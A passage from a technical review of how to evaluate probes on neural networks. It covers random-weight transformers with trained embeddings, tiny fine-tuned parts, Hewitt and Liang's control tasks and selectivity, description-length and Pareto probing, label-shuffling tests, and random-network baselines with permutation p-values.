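for some constant $c$. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a target with large weights. It covers deep untrained networks as well as shallow ones, so extra random layers don't remove the limit. Gradient training of the unit itself, by contrast, learns such functions easily.

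### Before or after the frozen network

These limits apply when the features stay fixed while the probe trains. This is true of an ordinary linear probe, which can only reweight what the frozen network has already computed. Training a change to the input embeddings does change the features, because it alters what every layer computes.

V-probing trains embeddings before the network and a linear probe after it, but nothing inside it. The special tokens come after the puzzle, and Qwen processes tokens from left to right, so their embeddings can affect only what the network computes at the query, not how it processes the clues. The rank-4 change to the embedding table, which contains about 97% of the trained parameters, applies to the clues as well. Training only the special tokens and the final linear probe would be a more conservative test, because the vectors for the clues would then be exactly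 those of the original model.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, measured how much the place matters. They built transformers with two layers of random, frozen weights and trained only the embeddings at the input (for tokens and for their positions) and the readout at the output. The networks had to learn four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after division by 199.
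- **Needle in a haystack:** read a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and give the value for one of them.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written digit by digit in reverse order.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy on test items, in percent, over ten random starts. The width is the number of activations in each vector.

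| Task | Embeddings and readout, width 1,024 | Embeddings and readout, width 16 | Embeddings only, width 1,024 | Readout only, width 1,024 | All weights, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

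The wide random network was perfect on all four tasks when its embeddings and readout were both trained. Training only the embeddings was enough for three of the tasks. Performance was poor on three tasks when only the readout was trained, as in an ordinary linear probe. On modular addition, training either part alone led to memorising. With only the embeddings trained, accuracy was 68.3% on the training items but close to chance on the test items.

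The parenthesis task has only four tokens, so at a width of 1,024 the trained embeddings and readout have roughly 70,000 parameters, about a ninth as many as Zhang and colleagues' probe on zebra puzzles. The two frozen layers have about 25 million random weights.

### Large effects from small trained parts

Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random transformer already implements these algorithms, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. For modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles, as they do in fully trained networks. The random layers then carried out the operations that turn two positions on a circle into a sum. The random weights did much of the computing, but only because training had found an encoding that suited them, so saying that the algorithm was "already there" understates the encoding's role.

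The networks were much worse at storing facts than at computing. Zhong and Andreas trained narrower networks, with a width of 128, to memorise 262,144 random associations. A fully trained network learned 80.5% of them, at 2.88 bits per parameter. A network with only its embeddings and readout trained learned 4.5%, at 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Its trained part was therefore very weak by the measure in Proposition C.1, yet similar trained parts on a wider random network were enough to add ten-digit numbers perfectly. Memorisation could not explain this, because there are about 10²⁰ pairs of such numbers.

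Steering a random network has limits too. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and readout of random transformers to imitate other, smaller transformers. Errors rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32, even when the random transformer was 512 wide. They explain this by showing that the trained embeddings confine the computation to a small part of activation space, so the method works only if the task fits there. On simple stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million.

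*Reservoir computing* is an older method that trains only a linear readout. The readout is applied to the state of a reservoir, a fixed random recurrent network whose state at any moment is a complicated mixture of recent inputs. The nonlinear computation and the memory therefore come from random weights. With enough random units, a trained linear readout can approximate any continuous function, but Yehudai and Shamir's theorem shows that the number of units needed can be impractically large.

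In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the BatchNorm parameters, which are spread throughout the network, and left all other weights random. BatchNorm is a standard component that rescales each feature in a layer, then applies two trained parameters, a multiplier and a shift. Deep image-recognition networks trained this way reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 32% of the time.

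Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the network worked much worse, so the difference came from where the parameters were. The features were random, and training set how strongly the network used each one, effectively switching off about a third.

In theory, one can even leave the whole network untrained and change only what goes in with the input. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, if one puts the right vectors before the input. They calculate these vectors by solving linear equations, so that the layer's output comes close to a weighted average of known values:

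$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2h^2}}$$

Each of the $n$ added vectors encodes one example, a point $x_i$ with its value $y_i$. Examples closer to $x$ have more influence, and $h$ sets how quickly that influence decreases with distance.

This result is only a limited concern for probing. The added vectors store a table of examples and the attention layer interpolates between them, which amounts to memorising with some smoothing. The table must be very large when the inputs have many dimensions. For functions whose values change at a bounded rate, Hsu and Lai's bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of added vectors and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many vectors. V-probing adds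 only a few special tokens, which is too few to store such a table.

### Thirteen parameters on a trained model

The smallest trained part comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ to

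$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest directions of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable, and many weight matrices can share them.

Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 of these numbers (26 bytes in all), and to 95% with 120. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to absorb many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward contains far less information, almost all of it relevant.

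The computation almost certainly comes from the frozen model's learned weights. The 13 trained parameters hold 208 bits, which seems too few to contain a general method for solving problems stated in English. The results also depend heavily on the frozen model. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters, while a Qwen model gained about five points from one. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

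They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their results under a different evaluation setup fit this explanation. There, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. If the setup alone can move the starting score by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain may also have come from the form of the answers. But the gains on harder tests were larger. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all the weights.

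This case shows that a tiny trained part can change what a network does, although it seems at first to support the argument from size, because the learned weights must do nearly all the computation. A researcher who saw only the 91% might conclude that the original model solved nine in ten problems on its own, but in the same experiment it solved about three in four. V-probing has tens of thousands of times as many trained parameters, so its score may also describe the altered network better than the original one.

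### A premise about form instead of size

The parity examples show that size is the wrong measure for Premise 2, which is that a probe this small could not produce the answers unless they were already worked out in its inputs. In those examples, 441 parameters can succeed where two million fail. A researcher has to show that it is hard for a probe of this form, with its trained parameters in this place, to produce the answers from features that the model did not learn.

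Mathematics can sometimes prove that a task is too hard for an ordinary linear probe alone, as it does for parities of many bits. No comparable theorem seems to exist for zebra puzzles and syllogisms, which are messier. Theorems about fixed features also don't apply to V-probing, because its trained embeddings change the features. In these cases the researcher has to run an experiment, attaching the same trainable part in the same place to a network with random weights. The random network must be as wide as the real one. A random transformer of width 16 failed at modular addition, and someone who tested only that width would have wrongly concluded that the task was too hard for trained embeddings and a readout.

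The training also has to be long enough. For three of their four tasks, Zhong and Andreas trained their random transformers on new examples in every batch, while Zhang and colleagues' probes went through the same 20,000 zebra puzzles ten times. Those probes scored near chance on the random network, so this amount of training wasn't enough to find a solution there, but longer training on fresh puzzles might be.

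## Testing a probe with random labels

A researcher can test a probe by attaching it to a random network, or by keeping the trained network and changing the labels. Hewitt and Liang changed the labels in their control tasks, where each word has the same random label wherever it appears. Because words recur, a probe that memorises their labels can score well on sentences outside its training data.

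### A random tag for every word

In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Hewitt and Liang build and use the control version as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Replace the real tag with the word's random tag everywhere the word occurs, in the training data and the test data alike.
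4. Train a probe of the same form on the new labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Here is an example with five words:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| old | adjective | noun |
| fish | noun or verb | determiner |
| they | pronoun | noun |
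| swim | verb | adjective |

Suppose the training sentences are "the old fish swim" and "they swim", and the test sentence is "they fish". If the control tag is "noun" for "they" and "determiner" for "fish", a probe that has memorized the control tags gets both words right. A probe that memorized the real tags the same way would mislabel "fish", which was a noun in training and is a verb here. For a word that never appeared in training, such as "boats", the probe can only guess the control tag. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the others.

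A control task detects memorising by testing the probe on held-out sentences, so the words in those sentences must also occur in the training data. A test for a general rule does not need this overlap.

### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with two layers above its word vectors. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. ELMo is far smaller than current models and works differently, so these results matter now mainly for what they show about probes.

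The table gives accuracy on the first layer in percent. The parameter counts are calculated from the form of each probe.

| Probe | Parameters | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,735 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Linear | 46,125 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,745 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,045 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
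| MLP, two layers of 1,000 | 2,071,045 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The five probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the control tags. The large MLPs could have reached most of their accuracy on the real tags by storing a tag for each word, although the table does not show that they did.

The rank-10 linear probe reduces the 1,024 activations to ten weighted sums and computes the tag scores from those. The MLP with ten hidden units does the same, but it also sets negative sums to zero and has ten extra biases. It has almost the same number of parameters as the rank-10 probe, but gets 80.6% of the control tags right, compared with 64.0% for the rank-10 probe. It even memorises more than the full linear probe, which has four times as many parameters. So parameter count is a poor predictor even of how much a probe memorises in practice.

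Hewitt and Liang's other task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammar. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe, which is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scores each pair by a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations.

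| Probe | Real edges | Control edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text credits the default bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but its results table gives that figure for the version with dropout.)

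One MLP did better on the random edges than on the real ones. This may be partly because a probe has only three behaviours to remember for edges, compared with 45 tags. A selectivity of 6.6 on edges is therefore not on the same scale as one of 26.0 on tags.

Hewitt and Liang also tried several common ways of limiting a probe. Small hidden layers and the right amount of weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences worked for tags but badly reduced accuracy on edges. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off activations during training. It helped the linear and bilinear probes but slightly lowered the selectivity of the MLPs on tags. Stopping training early made little difference for tags.

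A probe can be highly selective even if it computes part of its answer instead of reading the whole answer directly from the representation. On a representation with one circle for each digit of a number from 0 to 999, the five-unit MLP probe for evenness has only 41 parameters. That is too few to store a random label for each of the 1,000 numbers, so the probe would be highly selective even though it does the last step of the computation itself.

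The ELMo probes may have done something similar. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them into an answer that ELMo had not represented.

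### Comparing layers

Comparing layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe gets 97.2% of real tags right on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity rises from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second. The MLP shows the same pattern, with selectivity rising from 4.5 to 8.8.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A probe on that layer can use the word itself as a clue to its part of speech, which might explain the extra 0.6 points of accuracy. They describe the second layer's higher selectivity as consistent across probes, but the bilinear probe on edges is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

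### The dispute over selective probes

Because *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the most accurate probe available, it objects to choosing probes by selectivity. It proposes changing the representation instead of the labels. A control function $c$ replaces each vector with a less informative one, for example a vector that depends only on the word and not on its sentence. The gain is

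$$G = I(Z;R) - I(Z;c(R))$$

This is the information that the original representation adds to the reduced one. The earlier comparison between BERT and fastText estimated this quantity. It measures how much a sentence helps in tagging a word, whichever network processed the sentence.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that learns the task. They start from an identity for the cross-entropy of a probe $q$:

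$$H_q(Z \mid R) = H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the true probabilities of the labels given the representation, and the KL term is the number of extra bits the probe uses because its probabilities differ from $p$. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from high mutual information, from a probe that fits well, or from both.

The identity is correct, and it shows that the two explanations refer to different quantities, but it does not show how much of a probe's score is due to the model and how much to the probe. If two representations both preserve the whole sentence, they have the same mutual information with the tags, and any difference between the probes' scores comes from the KL term. That term depends on both the probe and how the representation arranges its information. The disagreement is also partly about the word "or". In a footnote, the paper that called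 the distinction a false dichotomy interprets Hewitt and Liang's "or" as exclusive.

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that the control-task criterion and the gain are equivalent, apart from terms that do not matter. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on it, because each word determines its control tag and the representation identifies the word. A probe got 92.8% of the control tags right in new sentences, which would have been impossible if the representation did not identify the word.

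The calculation changes without that assumption. Let $C$ be the control label and $\mathrm{KL}_C$ the control probe's extra bits. If the representation identifies the word, no uncertainty about $C$ remains for an ideal reader, and the control probe's cross-entropy minus the real probe's is

$$H_{q_C}(C \mid R) - H_q(Z \mid R) = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - H(Z \mid R)$$

If the representation also determines the real tag, the last term is zero. The difference then compares how closely the same kind of probe can fit the two tasks, and does not depend on mutual information. Selectivity in this form measures relative ease of learning, which seems closer to what Hewitt and Liang wanted than an estimate of mutual information would be.

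Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages and report that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz point out that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations just as low. But that suggests the rankings are unstable and gives little reason to think the criteria agree.

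*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. It trains a prompt for the frozen model instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on a control task that gave every word a random tag, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of the methods compared, which contradicted the paper's other experiments. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, the probe should learn the task from any representation.

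Hewitt and Liang's figures support this objection. The same linear probe gets 71.2% of the control tags right on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. To memorise the tags, the probe must be able to store the words' labels, but the network must also make the words easy to identify. The objection is stronger for V-probing because the trained embeddings come before the frozen layers, so those layers can also help with memorising.

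### Description length

Accuracy on the full training set does not measure how hard a task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that difficulty in the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label the probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob does not have a trained probe yet, so the total must include the bits needed to get one to him.

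In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
2. Both train a probe on those labels, starting from the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

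With $z$ for the labels, $r$ for the representations, $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items and $t_S$ for the size of the whole dataset, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Take 16 items with two classes, sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Suppose that a probe learns the real labels quickly and the control labels slowly, giving every correct label in a block the probability shown here:

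| Block | Real labels | Bits | Control labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | no probe yet | 4.00 | no probe yet | 4.00 |
| Next 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Last 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 4.12 |
| Total | | 5.88 | | 12.12 |

After training on all 16 items, both probes might label new items with perfect accuracy, even though one set of labels took twice as many bits to send.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word vector before ELMo has used any context.

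| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags took more bits with all ten.

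They call accuracy "wrong" in those eight cases, which is a little harsh. A word alone determines its control tag but not always its part of speech, so a probe that sees only the word can legitimately score higher on the control task. The code length also shows that the probe has to learn the control tags word by word, whereas it learns the real ones from far fewer examples.

A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights directly and includes the bits this takes in the code length. Training also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they take to send. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for control tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar lengths. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, whose ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed.

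Description length and selectivity rank layers 1 and 2 differently. The code for real tags is shorter on layer 1, so parts of speech are easier to learn from that layer. Selectivity is higher on layer 2, where memorising words is harder. A researcher who wants the layer with the most accessible grammar would choose layer 1, while one worried about memorised words might choose layer 2.

A short code, like high selectivity, doesn't show whether the probe extracted the answer from the representation or computed it, because a probe can learn a simple rule from few examples.

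### Accuracy against complexity

Pareto probing removes the need to choose a single probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in practice. The researcher trains many probes of different complexity on each representation and plots accuracy against complexity. A probe lies on the Pareto frontier if every simpler probe is less accurate and no equally simple probe is more accurate. One representation is clearly better than another for a given property if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. The area under the frontier, or hypervolume, summarises it in a single number.

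For linear probes, the measure of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which roughly tracks the matrix's rank. Adding this norm to the training loss with a larger or smaller coefficient produces simpler or more complex probes. For MLP probes, Ferreira and colleagues use the number of parameters. They advise comparing representations of similar width, because a narrow one may reach its best accuracy at a lower complexity and look better than it is.

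A frontier still depends on how one chooses to measure a probe's simplicity. By parameter count, Hewitt and Liang's MLP with ten hidden units is better than the full linear probe, since it has the same accuracy with less than a quarter of the parameters. By control accuracy, the linear probe is better because it memorises less.

### Shuffling labels item by item

Newer papers often use the name "control task" for a much weaker test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that gives inputs random labels, without the condition that a word always keeps the same label. Ferreira and colleagues' 2021 software, Probe-Ably, gives each example its own random label unless the user supplies control labels, although its demonstration on part-of-speech tagging uses Hewitt and Liang's version.

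Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained linear probes to tell whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contains conflicting answers. Accuracy across 16 models ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. When they shuffled the labels for 13 of these models, average accuracy fell to 0.332, close to the one in three expected from guessing. They conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and are not "simply separating arbitrary classes".

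A probe learns nothing about new items from random training labels, however much it can memorise. With three equally common classes, any probe trained on such labels will therefore be right on a third of held-out items, on average.

The figure almost certainly comes from held-out items. Huq and colleagues trained the probe on about 5,000 items, and many models of around eight billion parameters have vectors of 4,096 numbers. At that width, a flat boundary can typically fit random two-class labels for over 8,000 items, so accuracy on the training items would have been far above chance.

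Subtracting the same one third from every probe's accuracy doesn't change their ranking, so the result doesn't measure selectivity. On ELMo, shuffling the labels item by item would have given the linear probe and the largest MLP about the same control score, and the 22-point difference in their selectivity would have disappeared.

The test can still catch mistakes in an experiment:

- If the code scores a probe on its own training items by accident, a large probe will do far better than chance on shuffled labels.
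- If the label leaks into the probe's input, accuracy will stay high after shuffling, provided that the leak carries the shuffled label.
- If a researcher picks the best of many layers on the test set, the best shuffled score will be slightly too high. With 1,435 test items, as in Huq and colleagues' study, the best of 32 unrelated probes would score about 0.36 on average.
- If one class is more common than the others, the shuffled score may show that the true baseline is higher than equal guessing would suggest.

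A random-label test cannot detect a shortcut in the data, such as the difference in answer length in the original HaluEval, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between length and label.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of test. They trained linear probes on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. They then randomised either the training labels or the text from which the model computed its vectors, and tested on the original data. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they say demonstrates that the probes are "not learning the concepts themselves". But the accuracy of a probe that learned a concept entirely from its labels would also fall to 50% once those labels were random. In their limitations section, however, they allow that some of the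 accuracy may come from the probe.

Both papers include a more useful check, varying the size of the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the vectors before training, without using the labels. On layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe reached 74% with 20 parameters, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A very small linear probe can therefore recover much of the concept, but the last 11 points need a larger one. Huq and colleagues replaced their linear probe with an MLP, which raised validation accuracy by only a point on two larger models but from 0.73 to 0.83 on OLMo-2-1B. On that small model, the nonlinear probe seems to compute something that the linear one cannot.

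### Random labels tied to position

Other papers from 2026 keep more of Hewitt and Liang's design. They look for something that recurs in the data, as words do in sentences, and that a probe could exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the state's position. This is close to the original control task, with positions in place of words.

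A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its own success rate, so the control probe can still learn that early states succeed more often, but not which early states succeed. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone cannot explain the real probes' performance.

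*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small tasks in which a network has to keep track of something as it reads a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its control gives each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern in how labels change with position. On the parity task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. The paper calls this selectivity, but a probe of any size would again score at the baseline on this control, because one sequence's labels are unrelated to another's apart from patterns tied to position. The result is still sound as a test for cues from position.

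Suitable items to label are harder to find in fresh logic puzzles. Names and houses recur, so a researcher could give each name-house pair a fixed random answer and test how many a V-probe can store. But storing answers this way would not help with the real puzzles, because the right answer for a given name and house changes from one puzzle to the next. The control would measure how much the probe can memorise, but the greater worry is that the probe solves part of the puzzle.

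## What an untrained network and the plain input already give

To measure how much of the real task a probe could do with the text alone, which a control task doesn't show, researchers usually train the same probe on a network with random weights or train a classifier directly on the input. Both baselines often score well above chance, so chance is usually the wrong score to compare a probe with.

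### Why a random network helps a probe

A transformer with random weights gives each token a random vector. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, compared with 0 for perpendicular vectors. Each word therefore has a nearly separate direction that a linear probe can detect. These directions don't reflect meaning, so "king" is no closer to "queen" than to an unrelated word.

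The random layers above do not erase these vectors. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the word's original vector remains part of the sum. With the small random weights that models usually start from, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens it can reach and adds something close to the average of their vectors. Many models also add a vector for each position. The probe thus receives the word, some information about its position, and imprecise information about the words around it.

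A probe can still detect single words in an average of random word vectors. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a random vector of length 1, and the probe tests for "terrible" by taking the dot product of the average and that word's vector. If the word occurs once, it contributes 1/20, or 0.05, to the result. The other 19 words contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the signal is about six times the noise. In a text of 200 tokens, the signal is only twice the noise.

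A linear probe can judge film reviews about as well as a rough word count by adding up checks for words like "terrible" and "wonderful", even if the network beneath it has no information about what either word means.

### Untrained networks in 2018

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used ten tasks to probe networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Some of these networks were untrained, but they took trained word vectors as input, so only the layers above were random. Zhang and Bowman (2018) report in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that these untrained networks beat many trained ones on several tasks, including identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

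One of the ten tasks was to give the tense of the sentence's main verb. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies got 77.7% right, where guessing gets 50%, even though the main verbs in the test sentences did not occur as main verbs in training. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence, so Conneau and colleagues point out that a classifier can do well by relying on the other verbs, without finding the main one.

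Zhang and Bowman trained some LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as language models and others on translation and related tasks, and left one untrained. They then trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units on each network's representations to predict parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When trained on all the labelled data, the probe on the untrained network scored only 3 points below the probe on the best trained network for parts of speech and 8 points below it for supertags.

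With only 1% of the labelled data, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, but the untrained network fell below every trained one. It also fell below a lookup table that gave each word its most common tag and scored 62.3% on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, the probe on the untrained network memorised which tags went with which groups of neighbouring words. To check whether the network's vectors held the information needed for this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network. Training had apparently made grammar easier to read from the vectors but the exact neighbouring words harder to recover.

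The gap in probe scores between a trained and an untrained network depends on how much data the probe gets. A probe trained on millions of examples may score almost as well on the untrained network, even if the trained one makes the property far easier to learn.

### A hundred random networks

A score from a single random network could be unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using many random networks and treating the comparison as a statistical test. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

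The proposed test works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the model and record its held-out score, $T$.
2. Make $B$ copies of the model with fresh random weights.
3. Train the same kind of probe on each copy and record the scores $T_1, \ldots, T_B$.
4. Count how many of these scores are at least as high as $T$, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

A small p-value means that a probe on a random network would rarely score as well as the probe on the real model. The experiments used 100 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. For a p-value below 0.05, the probe on the real model had to score higher than the probes on at least 96 of the 100 copies.

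In the first experiment, linear probes used BERT's vectors to classify texts from IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. A separate probe was trained on each layer's vectors, averaged over each text, using 1,000 texts and ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the copies.

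This result shows that scoring above chance on this task was no evidence that the network had learned anything about sentiment. BERT's training may still have helped, because the probes had too little data to rule that out. Each had 769 weights and only about 900 training texts, few enough for a linear probe of that size to fit even random labels. Such probes can easily overfit, which makes their held-out scores noisy, and more texts might have separated BERT from the random copies.

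With 500 sentences, the probes for parts of speech were most accurate on BERT's middle layers, the only layers that did significantly better than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already easy to read from the tokens and survives the random layers, and a trained network has little room to do better when a random one scores highly.

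The third experiment repeated an earlier study that had found signs of a "world model" in language models. A linear probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the model's vectors, averaged over the tokens of the place's name. The model was Pythia-160m. This time the 100 copies kept the trained token embeddings, and only the transformer blocks above them had random weights.

The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings gave about 0.45 before any layer had processed them, and still about 0.38 after passing through all the random blocks. Pythia's own last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the difference is almost certainly real.

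A difference of 25 standard deviations can still be small, because the random copies may vary little. The paper calls Pythia's improvement over the random blocks slight. Most of what looked like a map of the world was already in the embeddings, where names of nearby places presumably have similar vectors because they occur in similar texts.

Researchers who test every layer this way also need to correct for the number of tests, as the salmon study showed. For BERT's 12 layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 239 random copies, so 100 are not enough.

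### Which weights to randomise

The BERT and Pythia tests randomised different weights, so they measure different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several more options. The table compares the main ones.

| Comparison network | What it shares with the trained model | What a higher score for the trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the tokenizer | Learned weights somewhere made the property easier to read |
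| Blocks random, trained embeddings kept | Also the learned word vectors | The learned blocks made it easier to read than random blocks do |
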